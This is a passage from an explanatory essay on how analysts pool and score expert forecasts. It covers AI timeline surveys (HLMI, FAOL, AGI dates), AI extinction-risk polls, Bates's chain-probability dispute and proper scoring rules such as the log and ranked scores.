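The headline date is also unstable. If a seventh person joins the early camp, the linear pool's even-odds date is about 8 years. If one person then moves from the early camp to the late one, that date rises to 38 years. The chance by year 20 changes much less, from 57% to 43%. The median pool's even-odds date changes even more than the linear pool's, from 5 years to 60, because its curve is that of whichever camp has four members.

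Six respondents split evenly between two confident camps would produce the same linear pool as six who each saw an even chance of the two scenarios. Six unsure respondents need evidence that nobody has yet, but the two camps may have evidence they haven't shown each other, so it is worth asking each camp what the other has missed. Plotting every respondent's median on a log scale is enough to reveal the camps, and the analyst can then publish a curve for each camp beside the pool, along with the number of people in it.

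## What pooling does to published AI timelines

News stories and policy papers usually reduce an AI forecast to a single year. Most of these years come from combining many people's answers, and the same year can mean different things in different surveys.

| Published year | Who answered | Milestone | How the answers became one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 50% point of a linear pool |
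| 2116 | 774 AI researchers, 2023 | FAOL | 50% point of a linear pool |
| 2073 | The researchers in both rows above | HLMI and FAOL merged | 50% point of a median pool |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of individual medians |
| 2047 | Superforecasters on the same panel, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of individual medians |

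### What the 2047 date describes

Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 researchers. To keep the survey short, they gave different people different questions, so only 1,714 answers went into the HLMI curve and 774 into the FAOL curve. The averaged curves reach a 10% probability in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

The 2047 date is the median of the pooled distribution, not the median researcher's answer. It falls between the dates from the raw answers, whose medians put the 50% date at 2043 for respondents asked for years and 2063 for those asked for probabilities.

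*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports 2047 as the survey's median, which is correct for the pool but easy to misread. It also states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones. Some respondents may have ignored that instruction, but the definition contains no deployment requirement that would make FAOL later.

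The published chart surrounds the averaged curve with a narrow 95% band, which readers could also mistake for agreement among the researchers. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average. If the researchers' probabilities for some year had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 1,714 of them would still have a margin of less than 2 points either way. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because the researchers had come to agree.

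### Every task or every occupation

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or only shortly after it. But in every round of the survey, the forecasts for FAOL have been more than half a century later than those for HLMI.

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
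| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after several others about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. That seems the most plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it by asking both questions in the same context.

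A third estimate from the 2023 survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates unchanged gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each researcher judged a single area and the last tasks to be automated may lie outside all of them.

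The December 2024 figures come from the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals used to build the invitation list.

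Portfolio doesn't say how AI Impacts pooled the answers. The rule may have changed, because Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, and the code offers a choice of rules. A change of rule would probably have little effect on the 50% dates, but it could greatly affect the 20% and 80% dates.

### Separating the rule from the merger

Adamczewski's headline curve for the 2023 survey gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The well-known HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, 26 years earlier. Most of that difference comes from his merging the HLMI and FAOL answers, rather than from his taking medians instead of means.

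The two effects can be separated because the linear pool of the merged answers is the average of the two published curves when both questions get equal weight, as they do in Adamczewski's version. His table gives 20%, 50% and 80% dates of 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI and 2051, 2110 and 2843 for FAOL. (Its 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116, although the table describes the same method.) Straight lines between the known points give approximate values for other years.

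| Year | HLMI, linear pool | FAOL, linear pool | Merged, linear pool | Merged, median pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 50% | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| 2073 | 62% | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| 2103 | 77% | 46% | 62% | 80% |

The two rules nearly agree around the 50% mark. On these straight lines, the merged linear pool reaches 50% in about 2080. Because the real curves flatten as they rise, the pool probably reaches 50% earlier, close to 2073. Adamczewski also found that his method gives much the same 50% years as the published one when the two questions are kept separate.

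The pooling rule matters much more away from the middle of the distribution. Merging moves the linear pool's 20% date from 2031 to about 2036, and switching to the median pool moves it to 2048. At the other end, the median pool is at 80% in 2103, while the merged linear pool is at only 65% by 2110.

Adamczewski suggests that a very short summary should say experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That summary relies on his median pool, a rule in which he has little confidence. The median pool puts 60% of the probability in that period, but the linear pool of the same answers puts only about 30% there, which would make the summary false.

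Merging the two definitions needs a separate justification. Adamczewski argues that they describe nearly the same event, and that readers given two dates will pick a favourite. He has some evidence for the second claim from 20 articles citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

That is a good reason not to publish HLMI alone. But weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, and weighting by the number of respondents would bring the merged linear pool's 50% date forward by about 12 years. An analyst who merges the questions should print both component dates beside the result, so readers can see that 2073 is a compromise between two questions and that few respondents may have had it in mind.

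### Why the linear pool starts early and finishes late

For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations that Adamczewski plotted, the linear pool is above the median pool in the early years and below it in the later years. This is because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

In the early years, most respondents give a probability close to 0%, so dissenters can only go higher, which raises the mean without changing the median. Suppose eight people out of ten give a milestone a 1% chance by some early date and two give it 60%. The mean is 13% and the median is 1%. Many decades later, most respondents are close to 100%, and dissenters can only go lower. If seven of the ten give 99% and three give 20%, the mean is 75% and the median is 99%.

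The FAOL answers follow this pattern closely. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities, and a minority of high ones pulls up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found a big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most respondents are nearly certain, while a substantial minority with lower probabilities still pulls down the mean. The HLMI answers follow the same pattern more mildly, without the two clusters.

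The early part of the pattern appears in the numbers people typed, so it doesn't depend on the curve fitting. Half the FAOL respondents gave probabilities for three fixed dates. Their mean and median probabilities were 6% and 0% for year 10, 12% and 2% for year 20, and 25% and 10% for year 50. For HLMI, the mean is above the median by about 8 points at year 10 and about 5 points at years 20 and 40, so the HLMI gap is smaller than the FAOL gap only at the later dates.

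The late part explains the strange date of 2843 for an 80% chance of FAOL. If a quarter of the respondents give a milestone only a 10% chance by some distant year, the linear pool can't exceed 77.5% for that year, even if everyone else is certain. The 80% date therefore depends almost entirely on the most sceptical respondents and on how the analyst drew the tails of their distributions. It shows that a sizeable minority doubts the milestone will come within any ordinary planning period, but the date itself has no value as a forecast.

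Someone preparing for AI to arrive early should be reluctant to use the median pool, because it would give the same low probability of early arrival whether 10% or 40% of the researchers expected it.

### The spread behind the merged curve

A quarter of the respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski shades this middle half on his chart instead of the band for the average, and this is the change he is most confident in. He also tried wider ranges, but the middle 95% covered almost the whole plot.

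Some of this width comes from how the questions were asked, not from disagreement about AI. Some respondents were asked about tasks and others about occupations, and within each group some gave years while others gave probabilities. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist could describe opinion as unstable instead of divided. A respondent who says 10% to one wording might have said 40% to another, and no method of averaging would reveal that.

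### Dates that assume arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of each answer separately for its 2026 AGI dates, rather than building a pooled curve. The experts' medians were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

That 2047 has little in common with the 2047 for HLMI. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of a human. HLMI is harder in two respects, because it includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human workers. The superforecasters' date also assumes that AGI will arrive, while the researchers' date comes from averaged probabilities and doesn't assume that HLMI will.

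Earlier, multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gave an even-odds date of 2057 or 2058. That was an approximation, and two versions of an invented three-person panel show how far off it can be. Each person gives the chance that a milestone ever arrives and the median year if it does. In both versions, the median chance is 80% and the median year is 2050. The versions differ only in which chance goes with which year.

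| | Doubter expects a late date | Doubter expects an early date |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 90%, 2035 | 90%, 2090 |
| Second person | 80%, 2050 | 80%, 2050 |
| Third person | 20%, 2090 | 20%, 2035 |
| Linear pool's median if the milestone arrives | 2042 | 2062 |
| Linear pool's median overall | 2062 | 2102 |

The waiting times run from 2026 and are lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.7. The shortcut of multiplying the medians gives 2056 for both panels, whereas the linear pool gives the two panels dates 40 years apart.

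The conditional medians move because assuming the milestone arrives weights each person by the probability they give to its arrival. In the first panel, someone who gives 90% gets 4.5 times the weight of someone who gives 20%, so her early date counts far more than the doubter's late one. In the second panel, the most confident person expects the latest date, so the conditional median moves later.

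People who doubt that AGI will arrive could realistically name either a late or an early year for it. Someone who doubts it because she thinks the obstacles are enormous will also name a late year. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or hit a wall may name an early one. The published medians don't show which pairing is more common.

Medians of separate answers can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 10/20/70. The three medians are 10%, 20% and 20%, which total only 50%. Murphy and colleagues, who run the same panel, avoid this by reporting averages for their scenario questions, although they use medians for most others. A reader who compares two headline figures from that panel may therefore be comparing an average with a median.

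### Pools of unlike forecasts

Pooling forecasts is harder in a literature review than in a survey, because the forecasts come from different people answering different questions at different times. While updating a review of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch, Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds. The pooled probability of AGI was 28% by 2030, 50% by 2043, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100.

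Atkinson found these figures similar to those from the method he compared them with, though slightly higher in the short and long term and slightly lower in between. The similarity is more reassuring about the arithmetic than about the inputs, because both methods used the same collection of forecasts.

What counts as one forecast may matter more than the pooling formula. If a survey enters as a single curve, a thousand researchers together get the same weight as one person's spreadsheet model. The survey's curve may already be a linear pool, an arithmetic mean of the respondents' forecasts, in which case taking a geometric mean across sources treats extreme answers differently at each level. The forecasts also may not be independent, because forecasters read one another and someone who built a model may have answered one of the surveys.

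Old forecasts need another adjustment as time passes. Atkinson's pool put 10% on AGI arriving by 2024 and 28% by 2030, and a straight line between them gives about 16% by 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, removing that 16% and rescaling the rest lowers the chance by 2030 from 28% to 14% and moves the even-odds date from 2043 to about 2049. This adjustment accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Other news about AI could easily outweigh it in either direction, so a fresh forecast is better than a rescaled old one.

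The forecasting platform Metaculus deals with ageing forecasts by giving newer ones more weight. On date questions its forecasters enter whole curves, and the community curve is a linear pool of these with unequal weights. This lets the pool respond to events before everyone has updated, but it also makes the result depend on who has updated. In the six-person panel used throughout, suppose A and E have updated recently and count three times as much as the others. The pooled chance by year 10 rises from 40% to 57%, even if both of them only confirmed their earlier forecasts.

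### Individual forecasts from one team

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its members' forecasts separately instead of pooling them. The forecasts in its November 2026 update are much earlier than any of the survey dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give chances of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

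Readers lose little here without a pooled forecast. The post has six authors, and if all six gave a forecast and the extremes are 35% and 65%, the plain average must lie between 40% and 60%. Publishing the range also prevents readers from mistaking an average for a view they all share.

A narrow range among six colleagues is a poor measure of how uncertain the question is. The six work together, share a model and were reacting to the same report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The survey respondents had no common model to make their answers more alike, and the middle half of their answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

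Lifland and colleagues checked their view with several simple methods, and most of these produce a single date for the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
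| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The team's own model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates resemble single-number forecasts from respondents who share a source. They fall within about a year and a half of one another, but the methods share some of their data, so an error in those data would move several dates at once. Treating the dates as point masses would give no chance to any date after 2028. The team's recent record is a reason to use a wider distribution, because less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given under 4% probability to the rate of AI-driven progress that the team now infers.

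The members' views have also changed a lot over time. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was 2033 as of July 2025 and January 2035 as of January 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the team's timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that by November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had dropped from about 2030 to 2027. Pooling his January forecast with a colleague's November one would treat a change in views over time as disagreement between forecasters.

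Other commentators read the same month's evidence differently. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that OpenAI's data on real work show much slower growth than forecasts such as *AI 2027* implied. Part of the dispute is about which company to look at. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, while Naam relies on OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

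The AI Futures dates are not early answers to the survey questions, because a superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than HLMI and the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a member gave 2027 a 60% chance on that assumption, and thought there was a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, her overall probability for 2027 would be 45%.

Some of the difference remains after allowing for definitions. Automating all white-collar work is roughly comparable to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, and the institute's expert medians imply only about a 20% chance of that by 2039, while the AI Futures members give 35% to 65% before 2028. The institute finished its survey in May, six months before the METR report, so some of its experts might now give earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the computer scientists,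 economists, industry staff and policy specialists on their panel, while leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. A panel's mix of economists and computer scientists may therefore matter less than whether it includes people who expect the technology within a few years.

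## Pooling single probabilities for one event or a chain of events

A single probability is a complete answer to a yes/no question, so the analyst doesn't have to supply a missing spread. E's and F's answers would have been much easier to pool if someone had asked them for the probability that the milestone would arrive by year 10. The analyst still has to choose which kind of average to use, and that choice is harder when several other things must happen before the event can.

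Public statements can be incomplete even for yes/no events. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%. Irving's answer can be pooled as it stands, but Nanda's is a lower limit, so entering 10% for him gives the lowest pooled probability consistent with his statement.

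### What a range around a probability can add

People often want to put a range around a probability, such as "10%, but it could be from 1% to 40%". The range is useful if it describes how far new evidence might move the 10%, or if each value comes from a different model of the world and the speaker doesn't know which is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an example of the second kind. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone adopts both figures, gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and for simplicity treats slow progress as the only alternative. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

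Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the catastrophe were coming. It saves 4 on average, so she should buy it. Someone who gave 4% under both kinds of progress would make the same choice. For a single decision she has to make today, only the mean of her distribution matters. If she used the median, which is 2%, she would wrongly turn down the safeguard.

Splitting her estimate into 2% and 10% helps her if she can wait. By 2030 she will know how fast AI has progressed, and she can buy the safeguard only if progress was rapid. Waiting gives her a 25% chance of a net gain of 7, or 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if she buys now. This ignores any catastrophe before 2030. The person whose estimate is 4% under both kinds of progress gains nothing by waiting. So an interviewer should ask, "What could you learn that would change your answer, and what would you change it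 to?" instead of asking for a range.

### When the mean and the median differ

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio reports a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the round published in September 2026.

As with the early dates for HLMI and FAOL, a minority of high answers pulls up the mean. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If those who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 15%, the top 26% must have averaged about 50% and would account for roughly 70% of the mean.

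A government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard should start from the mean, which is the result of linear pooling and suits a decision-maker who can't tell which respondent is right. If the safeguard costs 12% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying at the mean probability of 18.3%, but at least half of the researchers gave 10% or less and would reject it based on their own estimates. The median describes opinion among the researchers, so a journalist reporting what they think should start from it.

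The mean and median also differ in how much they have changed. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the same question in 2023 produced a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The median has since doubled, while the mean has risen by about an eighth. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people favour round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. Since 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred had said 5% instead.

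Who answers can matter more than which average the analyst uses. At the public event at Harvard, the audience's mean was 50.5% beforehand, and the median was in the 40–60% band. The two averages agree, but the respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered a slightly different question.

Close agreement isn't reassuring either if the respondents have copied from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 language models. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. According to the paper, the models' answers are not independent and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. An analyst who added the models to a human panel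 would partly be counting old surveys again.

### Answers that differ by orders of magnitude

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, shows a much wider spread. Participants received background material, and the experts debated the questions before giving their final answers. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. (Extinction alone is a narrower outcome than the one in the AI Impacts question.)

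The eightfold gap between the groups is small compared with the differences within each group. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the other superforecasters the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

If five people give 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.001% and one in a trillion, the choice of average can change the result by a factor of hundreds. The right-hand column shows the results if the last person says one in a million instead.

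| Summary | Lowest answer is one in a trillion | Lowest answer is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.003% | 0.04% |

The geometric mean rises about sixteenfold because one very sceptical person has become slightly less sceptical. This would be reasonable if people could tell one in a million from one in a trillion, but the tournament's organisers found that wording alone can change answers by a similar factor. When they asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million.

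The person who said 10% contributes 2 of the mean's 2.2 percentage points. A decision-maker who uses the mean is treating this person as having a one-in-five chance of being right. She should find out why that person said 10% before she spends much time choosing a formula.

### Multiplying answers along a chain

Some events require several steps in turn. With two steps, the event's probability is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose one respondent gives 3% to each step and another gives 33% to each. The analyst can multiply only answers from the same person, or can also multiply one person's answer for the first step by the other's answer for the second.

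| Method | Products | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 0.09%, 10.9% | 5.5% | about 1% |
| Mix answers freely | 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99%, 10.9% | 3.2% | about 1% |

The two means differ because of a general rule for two steps:

Mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The *covariance* measures how much people who give high answers to one step also tend to give high answers to the other. Here the mean answer at each step is 18%, and 18% × 18% is 3.24%. Each respondent is 15 points from the mean, in the same direction both times, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Adding the two gives a mean product of 5.5%. Free mixing sets the covariance to zero. If one respondent had said 3% then 33% and the other 33% then 3%, the covariance would be negative and the mean product would be only 1%.

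Keeping each person's answers together is correct if the two people hold rival views of the world and one of them is right. The first step happening would then be evidence for the person who thought it more likely. Her weight would rise from 50% to 33/36, or 92%, which would raise the pooled chance of the second step from 18% to 30.5%. Multiplying 18% by 30.5% gives 5.5% again. Free mixing leaves out this update. It is suitable when being right about one step doesn't make a person more likely to be right about the next, as might be true if one step concerned chip production and the other the law.

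The geometric mean is about 1% under both methods. Someone who relied on it would refuse to pay 2 for a ticket that pays 100 if both steps happen, even though the ticket is worth 5.5 or 3.2, depending on the method.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates combined free mixing with the geometric mean in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, his entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if someone builds AGI. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

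Bates started from a six-step chain that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, and surveyed 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk. Each respondent gave a single probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Bates averaged these with the geometric mean of odds, after changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
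| Strong incentives exist to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

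These six averages multiply to 18.7%. Bates argued that multiplying averages hides how often a chain contains one step with a low probability. He had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had earlier used the same method to explain why we see no alien civilisations. The geometric mean of the odds across the 5,000 products was 1.6%, and just over half of the products were below 3%.

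Bates's argument relies on the fact that low answers pull a product down further than high answers can raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and multiplying by an answer of 100% can't raise that. When Bates replaced the survey's wide spread with variations of at most 1% around Carlsmith's figures, the effect disappeared, as expected. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do.

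Critics replied that disagreement among respondents differs from uncertainty about which world we live in. For example, one respondent might think that a coin toss in 2040 will decide our survival, while another thinks that AI alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't say which. Both would answer 50%, and Bates's method treats them identically, although only the second thinks we could be in either a low-risk or a high-risk world.

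Bates answered with a comparison to faulty wiring. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a district, the average risk of fire might be 10%, but each house has a risk of either 1% or 50%, and its owner should find out who did the work. That is good advice because the owner can look up the electrician's name. The survey's respondents gave different numbers, but the survey doesn't identify a comparable fact that separates the low answers from the high ones.

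The critics also objected to mixing answers from different people. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers freely gives a mean of 2.6%, mostly because it creates combinations of answers that neither person believes.

Bates replied that the correlations in his data were modest and mostly involved the alignment step. In the discussion he also calculated the result while keeping each respondent's answers together, which lets readers separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the average.

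| Treatment of the survey answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers freely | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing nearly halves the mean, which Bates thought tolerable when people's answers differ by a factor of ten or more. Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from switching to the geometric mean, which divides the result by about six with mixing and by more than seven without it.

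The use of the geometric mean is the hardest part of the essay to defend. Bates reported that about 5% of his simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. If we have a 5% chance of living in such a world, these worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%. Critics pointed out that fair betting odds therefore have to come from the arithmetic mean. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, that both averages had a plausible defence, and that his main point was to look at the whole distribution. This is a fair defence of the distribution, but it gives little support for the headline figure.

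The 1.6% also depends heavily on the lowest answers. When Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Another critic suspected that people give poor answers to long chains, either because they avoid probabilities near 100% or because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The survey offers some support for this. Bates also asked for the overall probability directly, and the geometric mean of odds for those answers was 23.2%. The same average for the products of respondents' six step probabilities was 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference suggests that many people's step probabilities were inconsistent with what they believed about the overall probability.

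A chain also counts only one route to the outcome. If catastrophe could happen even when one of the steps doesn't, the product is too low no matter how well people estimate each step. Bates agreed that the model's structure deserved separate study, but said he had found only one published model with a probability for every step, and invited critics to publish others.

### Collecting a chain from a panel

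An analyst who needs probabilities for a chain of events should ask each respondent for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. If a respondent's step probabilities multiply to 2% but her overall answer is 20%, the analyst should show her both numbers and let her decide which to change. She may have set the step probabilities too low, or she may be thinking of another route to the outcome that the chain leaves out.

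When each person answers every step, the analyst should multiply each person's own answers and then average the products, using the arithmetic mean if the result will guide a decision. When different specialists answer different steps, the analyst has to multiply answers from different people and can't estimate the covariance between steps from those answers. The analyst then has to judge whether the specialists who gave high answers share a view of the world that would make the later steps more likely too.

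If a respondent gives only an overall probability, such as 20%, the analyst can pool it with the products of the other respondents' step probabilities, without imputing a spread or guessing her probability for each step.

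## Checking the pool and reporting it

When a question resolves, the analyst can compare the pool with the outcome using a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score works for yes/no questions, but a forecast of a date needs a rule that covers the whole distribution. The rule should also be *proper*, meaning that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

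### Scoring a whole distribution

The *log score* depends only on the density *f* that the forecast gave to the actual date *y*:

Log score = −ln *f*(*y*)

A lower score is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), minimizing this score is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most popular way to estimate a probability distribution from data.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or ranked score for short, uses the cumulative curve F instead:

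Ranked score = ∫ (F(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *y*})² d*t*

The term 1{*t* ≥ *y*} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. The score, which is in years, therefore adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's curve and the curve of someone who knew the date in advance. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that this is the Brier score for "Has it arrived by year *t*?", added up over every *t*.

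Suppose the example panel's milestone arrives in year 15. E and F appear twice in the table, once as point masses and once with the borrowed spread.

| Respondent | Miss of the median | Ranked score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 7.6 years | 5.1 |
| B | 3 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 |
| C | 5 years | 4.3 years | 3.4 |
| D | 25 years | 19.0 years | 4.1 |
| E, point mass | 9 years | 9 years | infinite |
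| E, borrowed spread | 9 years | 5.4 years | 4.1 |
| F, point mass | 15 years | 15 years | infinite |
| F, borrowed spread | 15 years | 10.6 years | 3.8 |

As a point mass, E's forecast has zero density everywhere except year 6. Since −ln 0 is infinite, she would get the same infinite score whether the milestone came in year 7 or year 70. Her average score across questions would also be infinite, however many good forecasts she made on the others.

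The ranked score penalizes her much less. Her curve jumps from 0 to 1 at year 6 and the outcome's curve does so at year 15, so they differ by 1 for nine years and agree everywhere else, which gives a score of 9. The ranked score of a point mass always equals its absolute error.

A point mass that hits the date exactly causes the opposite problem, because its density there is infinite. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the log score rewarded artificially tall spikes on the few values the outcome could take. If the analyst records only the year of arrival, they can fix this by scoring the probability each forecast gave to that whole year.

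The two scores also rank A and D differently. A does much better than D on the ranked score but worse on the log score, because the ranked score is measured in years and D's long tail covers many of them. If the analyst measures time in logarithms, D's ranked score becomes better than A's (0.59 against 0.80), while the differences between people's log scores stay the same. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the ranked score for this kind of reversal. It also objects that a forecast scores well when the outcome falls near its median, even if the forecast put little probability there. The researcher who was torn between 5 and 60 years would get her best possible ranked score if the milestone came in year 17, a date she thought very unlikely.

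For waiting times, the ranked score on the logarithm of the time is a sensible main score, along with the log score for forecasts that have a density. The log score is better for checking whether a forecaster treated the outcome as very unlikely.

One outcome can't show which pooling rule is best. If the milestone comes in year 15, the logarithmic pool scores better because it gives that year a probability of about 3.3%, compared with 2.1% from the linear pool. If it comes in year 100, the linear pool scores better, with 0.08% against 0.008%. Beating the average respondent doesn't show that the linear pool is good either, because Krüger's result guarantees that it will do so under the ranked score.

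The analyst can start scoring before the milestone arrives by adding up the squared gaps so far. If nothing has happened by year 10, E's penalty is already 4 years as a point mass and about 2 years with the borrowed spread. These partial scores favour people who named late dates, because only early forecasts can have failed by then.

### Comparing people who gave a range with people who didn't

Neither score is fair to point-only respondents if the analyst takes their numbers literally. The log score rules them out, and the ranked score penalizes them for not giving a range, even when they know as much as everyone else. Suppose the lognormal curve with the borrowed spread describes E's beliefs and is correct. Her expected ranked score is then 3.7 years if she reports the whole curve, but 5.0 if she reports only her median.

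Nane and Cooke (2024) work through a similar case in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the correct distribution has an expected ranked score of 1/6, and a point mass at 0.5 has an expected score of 1/4. A forecaster who rules out half of the possible outcomes by spreading her probability evenly from 0 to 0.5 also gets 1/4, so very different mistakes can produce the same expected score.

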